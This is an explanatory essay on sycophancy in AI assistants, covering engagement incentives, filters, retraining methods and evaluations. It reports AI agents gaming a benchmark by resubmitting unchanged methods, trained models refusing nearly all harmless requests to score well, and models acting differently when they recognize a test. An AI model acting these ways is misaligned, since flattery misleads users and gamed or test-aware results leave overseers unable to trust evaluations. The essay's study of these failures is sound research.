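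Companies that sell assistants also have a commercial reason to increase use. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that a newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. This incentive could be weaker than it is for a feed whose advertising revenue grows with time spent, since subscribers pay the same however long they chat, but those who stop using the assistant will eventually cancel.

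OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement", and its spokeswoman Hannah Wong told the Times that return visits show ChatGPT is useful. They often do, as they do for feeds. But OpenAI chose HH partly because people returned to it more, then withdrew it within days. In an earlier study of nearly 1,000 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Loneliness may have led them to use it more, but even then, heavy use would be a poor measure of benefit.

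The Meta results are a stronger objection to the comparison. If raters favor agreement only slightly, and mostly when it is deserved, ratings may be a better proxy for an assistant's quality than comments are for a feed's. This objection applies better to paid raters and carefully designed surveys than to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which more closely resemble likes.

### How assistants differ from feeds

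Training directly changes what an AI assistant writes, while social media ranking relies on publishers and political parties to adapt their posts. The assistant can produce a flattering reply to any opinion, however unusual. A new objective is also more powerful for an assistant than for a social media platform, because retraining can alter everything the assistant writes, with no independent authors who can keep writing for likes after the change.

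Conversations are also private. A flattering answer doesn't spread through reshares as a false post can, but no other reader sees it and can object. Before its problems became public, OpenAI was searching conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations, not for signs of psychological distress. Outsiders can audit some aspects of assistants more easily than those of feeds, because they can send the same question to a hundred models and compare the answers. But they can't easily see how an assistant behaves after months of conversation with someone whose preferences it has stored.

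Finally, a feed predicts each user's reactions separately, so someone who clicks on insults mostly affects their own feed. But many people share one trained assistant, so a thumbs-up from someone who enjoys flattery can help make it more flattering for everyone. Sharing one model also let OpenAI withdraw a bad update from hundreds of millions of people in about a day. A shared model still doesn't treat everyone alike, as the simulated therapy users and the profile tests show, so an update that looks harmless on average may be bad for the people who are easiest to flatter.

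## Filters, warnings and retraining as remedies for flattering assistants

Developers can moderate a flattering assistant's answers with usage rules, filters, warnings or extra instructions, or they can retrain the model so that flattery no longer receives a higher reward. Most published measurements are of retraining, and most were made on small models.

### Why single answers are hard to police

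A filter works best on answers that are harmful in themselves, such as instructions for making a weapon. Flattering answers rarely are. If someone wants to leave a steady job to open a cafe that serves soggy cereal, an assistant might call the idea original, suggest a menu and then draft a resignation letter. None of these replies breaks a rule, and all three would be reasonable help for someone with savings and a good plan. A filter could catch them only by detecting that the plan is bad, which the assistant failed to do.

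The harm can also build up in small steps. In an invented example, the person starts out 30% sure of the plan, and each approving reply multiplies the odds by 1.1. No reply adds more than 2.4 percentage points, but after 20 of them the person is 74% sure. A filter that checks one reply at a time could easily pass all 20.

Social media companies get some help from users who report posts, but a flattered user has little reason to complain.

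A classifier that reads whole conversations could detect the drift, but it would raise many false alarms because crises are rare. If 1 conversation in 1,000 involves a user in crisis, and the classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others, only about 8% of its flags are correct. That accuracy is acceptable if a flag makes the assistant mention a crisis line, but not if it locks the account.

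### Warnings, breaks and added instructions

Disclaimers may do little, because telling people that advice came from an AI didn't reduce its influence in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. A standing notice that the assistant can make mistakes also doesn't help people decide which answers to doubt, because it appears under every answer.

Break reminders, which Kleinberg and colleagues suggest for feeds, should also help people who chat with an assistant longer than they want to. But ending a chat doesn't correct a false belief, and someone convinced by the flattery may see no reason to stop.

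Developers can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions an assistant receives with every conversation, as OpenAI did before it withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update. A company can write a new prompt in hours, and the prompt affects every answer, as a new objective does. But it leaves the model's trained tendencies in place, and OpenAI did not publish how much its prompt change helped.

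There is better evidence that such instructions help with harmful requests. Anthropic compared Claude Opus 5 without a system prompt to the version on its own website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. With the instructions, the model handled harmful requests better in both single exchanges and longer conversations. The comparison didn't cover flattery, though, and other companies that build products on the model have to write their own instructions.

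*MONICA* (2025) describes a method that monitors a model as it reasons and corrects signs of sycophancy before they reach the final answer. Most earlier fixes that avoid retraining correct only the final answer.

### OpenAI's changes after the rollback

In the account it published on May 2, 2025, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only a proxy measure or a tester's impression, and even if user trials looked good. Under that rule, the testers' unease about the April update could have stopped its launch.

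The company also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks. It planned to let volunteers try some models early, to give hands-on testing more weight, and to publish the known limitations of even minor updates.

These remedies mostly change what happens after training. In its account, OpenAI calls the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal "often useful" and doesn't promise to remove it or reduce its weight. OpenAI reasons that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That is probably true, but a thumbs-down can also penalize an honest answer, as in the failed-booking simulation by Williams and colleagues.

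An expert quoted by Fortune (2025) said targeted fixes might bring small improvements, but fully addressing sycophancy would require more substantial changes to training.

### Rating advice after the outcome

One such change is to collect ratings later. People normally rate advice before they know how it turned out, so an assistant can earn a good rating by making them too optimistic. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that incentive with reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

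Their main test case is a shopping assistant. It can see the features of three products, but the customer can't and has to ask. In simplified form, the two possible ratings are

rating now = sum of (customer's belief in each outcome × value of that outcome)

rating in hindsight = sum of (simulated chance of each outcome × value of that outcome)

The simulated chances come from a model that isn't given what the assistant told the customer. The assistant can therefore raise the second rating only by changing what the customer does, not what the customer expects.

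Suppose a television is worth 1 to a customer if it meets their needs and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. One television has a 20% chance of meeting their needs. If the assistant praises it until the customer is 90% sure it will and buys it, the rating is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 at the time and, on average, 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 in hindsight. If the assistant is honest and the customer buys nothing, both ratings are 0. The flattering answer therefore gets a higher rating than the honest one at first but a lower one in hindsight.

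Liang and colleagues had a language model play the customer. It talked to two versions of the assistant, decided what to buy, learned whether the product met its requirements and then chose the better conversation. The researchers trained small open models on 10,000 such comparisons, and others on choices the simulated customer made before learning the outcome. In the models trained on these earlier choices, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit to the customer fell below zero.

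They then tested the trained assistants on 200 people.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned products | 64% | 23% |

The benefit score is −1 for an unsuitable product. For a suitable one, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the person paid.

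Right after the conversation, both groups were about equally satisfied, so a survey then would not have revealed the problem. The result also suggests that an assistant can be honest without losing much approval.

However, shopping is an easy case, because a television either has the required resolution or it doesn't. Predicting whether an apology would save a friendship is much harder, and a simulator whose predictions are too optimistic in the same way as the assistant's could still reward bad advice. The training also had little effect on general sycophancy. On a separate benchmark, the sycophancy rate fell from 68.5% to 66.7% with hindsight ratings and rose to 70.0% with immediate ones.

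### Penalties for agreement

Developers can also penalize sycophancy directly. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Papadatos and Freedman, who built a probe, a simple detector that reads a reward model's internal activity, and used its output to adjust the reward. When they picked the best-scoring of several answers under the adjusted reward, several open models became measurably less sycophantic.

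The benefit depends on how many agreeing answers the probe detects, as the idealized training formula from Shapira and colleagues illustrates. In the earlier example, agreeing answers scored 0.41 points more than corrections, and training at a pressure of 5 raised agreement with a user's mistake from 30% to 76%. If the probe detects every agreeing answer and takes 0.5 points off each, the same training lowers agreement from 30% to 21%. If it detects only half of them, agreement still rises to 64%, and more than 90% of the agreeing answers after training are ones the probe misses.

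Penalizing flattery in the reward therefore has the same limitation as moderation, because the penalty applies only to flattery the detector catches. Training makes this worse by pushing the model toward whatever the detector misses.

Another approach is to reward several qualities separately. Mohsin and Fox (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, argue that a single score can't distinguish a model that gives in to the user from one that ignores the evidence it has been given. They split the reward into five terms, which reward resisting pressure, using the supplied context, keeping a consistent position, not agreeing for its own sake, and getting the facts right. Training with the split reward reduced sycophancy in all five models. On one test, in which users hint at the answer they expect, sycophancy fell by up to 17 percentage points, even though the training hadn't included that kind of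 pressure.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) has the model answer the same question many times and bases the reward on how the answers compare, so training needs no known correct answers or human ratings. The experiments suggest that most of the benefit comes from rewarding rarer answers. That makes sense if the flattering answer is the common one, but such a reward could also favor an unusual mistake.

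In training on written principles, a language model grades answers against a list of rules. This can backfire if the rules put harmony ahead of correction, as some did in the tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues.

### AI agents as alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that search on their own for training methods to mitigate ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and susceptibility to jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to two days. They read the literature, wrote training programs and tested them on a small open model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. The rules barred them from copying a stronger model's answers or using test questions.

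The agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten failures in tests the agents never saw. It also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had proposed methods for seven of the failures. But the researchers had only one attempt, while the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores.

Chen and colleagues measured progress on each test as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

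share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that resists pressure 40% of the time before training and 55% afterwards has closed 25% of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these shares across the tests. This mean is zero if any test shows no progress, so a method can't score well by excelling at one test and failing another.

For sycophancy, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. One test checks whether the model's feedback on a piece of writing depends on the user's opinion of that writing. Another uses posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers repeated the search with different restrictions to find out what mattered most.

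| What the agents could use | Overall gap closed | Feedback test | Reddit test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation of public examples | 6.0% | 41.0% | 1.5% |
| Imitation of any examples, including self-generated ones | 4.5% | 37.0% | 1.1% |
| The same, plus self-distillation | 18.7% | 61.9% | 12.9% |
| Any method | 26.4% | 67.7% | 33.3% |

The winning method copies the model and pushes the copy's internal activity away from the direction associated with sycophancy, which produces a less sycophantic "teacher". Training then moves the original model's word probabilities toward the teacher's. This step, called distillation, makes the change part of the original model, so nobody has to adjust its internal activity while it is in use.

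The training minimizes a measure of the difference between the two models, which in its standard form is

divergence = sum of (teacher's probability × log(teacher's probability / model's probability))

The sum covers every possible next word. For example, if the teacher gives "no" a 70% chance and "yes" 30%, while the model gives "no" 30% and "yes" 70%, the divergence is 0.7 × log(0.7/0.3) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.7) = 0.34. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. An example to imitate contains only one next word, while the teacher supplies a probability for every possible next word. This extra information may explain why distillation helped so much more than extra examples did.

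Even the best method closed only about a quarter of the gap. Its overall score of 26.4% implies that it closed only about 8% of the gap on the third test, which measured whether a factual answer changes with the user's stated belief. The real gains are probably somewhat smaller, because each row of the table comes from a single search and each figure is the best of at least 150 noisy attempts.

For all ten failures, the retrained model also scored lower on a test of following precise instructions. No single drop was statistically significant, but drops in all ten cases are unlikely to be due to chance. The study's check for lost abilities could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

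In an early test on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. Trained on about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version. But Sonnet 5 had used that audit to choose the training data, so the comparison may favor its method.

### When a test becomes the target

Chen and colleagues' experiments also show how a new measure can mislead. In one experiment, agents tried to make a model refuse harmful requests, and a separate check rejected methods that also made it refuse harmless ones. On one test, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap, while the accepted ones closed only 28.6%. With the worst of the rejected methods, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests. Refusing nearly everything was the easiest way to get a high score, much as starting arguments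 was when Facebook awarded points for comments.

In a sycophancy experiment, researchers required agents to use more unusual methods. The winning method matched or beat earlier results on the target tests, but did worse than before when an AI auditor questioned the model in open-ended conversations, where the model was only slightly better than the untrained one.

Making a sycophancy test a condition of release carries a similar risk if a company keeps training new versions until one passes. Suppose 20 versions all flatter users 10% of the time, and the company tests each on 200 prompts. By luck alone, the best-scoring version will typically flatter users on only about 6% of its prompts. The company can avoid being misled by testing that version again on new prompts.

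The agents also discovered this trick. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance.

Some companies now include sycophancy tests in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Anthropic included an investigation of sycophancy in its card for Claude Opus 4.5. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic called sycophancy "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6, but added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, describes the model's results on user wellbeing and mental health as comparable to Opus 5's.

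A phrase like "markedly improved" doesn't give the size of the change or the remaining rate of sycophancy. It also describes one model and its predecessor on the company's own tests. The earlier comparison of 102 models found no general decline in support for the user's position. Both findings could be right if the tests measure different kinds of sycophancy.

A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and found signs in 43% of the transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company offers little or no estimate of how this changes behavior. If a model corrects users mainly when it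 suspects a test, a sycophancy test would understate how much it flatters users in ordinary conversations.

### Assistants that never give in

Standing firm is a virtue only when the assistant is right. Suppose its first answers are correct 80% of the time, and users object to 90% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. When a user objects, the chance that the answer was wrong is

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%

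An assistant that never gives in would be wrong in most of these disputes. If users objected equally often to right and wrong answers, the assistant's chance of being wrong would be only 20%, and it should usually hold its position. A test in which the user is always mistaken can't distinguish good judgment from stubbornness. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) raises this concern and argues that efforts to reduce sycophancy should preserve a model's ability to change its mind.

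Training data can address flattery directly. The agents' best method against deception used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a statement was true or false, and the model learned to accept the true statements and correct the false ones. One of the human researchers proposed a similar safeguard, in which about a quarter of the examples that pressure the model would push it toward the truth.

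### The protests over GPT-4o

Users can also object to a less flattering assistant because it feels cold. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT, and many users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), they described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist and called its successors "cold" and "soulless". OpenAI temporarily restored the model for paying users, then announced that developers would lose access in February 2026.

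*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes a user who said that having to switch was "like meeting a new person". A Japanese user in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) reported crying all morning. But another user in that study had a complaint unrelated to warmth, saying that the new version struggled with reasoning and sometimes contradicted itself.

Many protesters were also angry at OpenAI. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts by theme. Around 15% were about people's experiences with GPT-4o, and a similar share were about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. Other posts were about how much notice users got and the arrangements for switching.

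The protests are poor evidence that people want flattery, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways and the people who joined a campaign were probably among those most attached to GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models, rejects the most common complaint, that the newer model was less empathetic.

Still, the protests persuaded OpenAI to bring back a model it had just replaced, so a company that makes its assistant less pleasing may face similar pressure. One researcher cited in the same paper considered the attachment a safety concern, because a model that responds very well to emotions can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. Warmth may also be hard to separate from flattery. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* cites a 2026 article in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training models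 to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

### Severe cases and a missing comparison

Retraining makes bad answers less common but doesn't eliminate them, and even a very low rate can affect many people. Suppose 500 million people use an assistant each week, 1 in 1,000 of them is in crisis, and the assistant encourages a dangerous plan or delusion in 2% of those cases. That is 10,000 people a week. If retraining prevents three-quarters of these failures, 2,500 remain. A filter that catches 90% of the rest would cut that to 250. For someone in immediate danger, a filter can also show a crisis line or alert trained staff, even if the assistant's reply is poor.

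No published study seems to have compared filtering and retraining as remedies for sycophancy in the same model. Anthropic's test of Opus 5 varied only the prompt, and Chen and colleagues varied only the training. A proper comparison would need four versions of one assistant: the original, one with a filter, one with retraining and one with both. Researchers would have to test all four in long conversations, including some in which the user is right.

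The version with both remedies would be the most informative, because the estimate of 250 assumes that the filter works as well after retraining as before, which may be false. Retraining probably removes the most blatant flattery first, leaving the subtle cases that a filter is most likely to miss.
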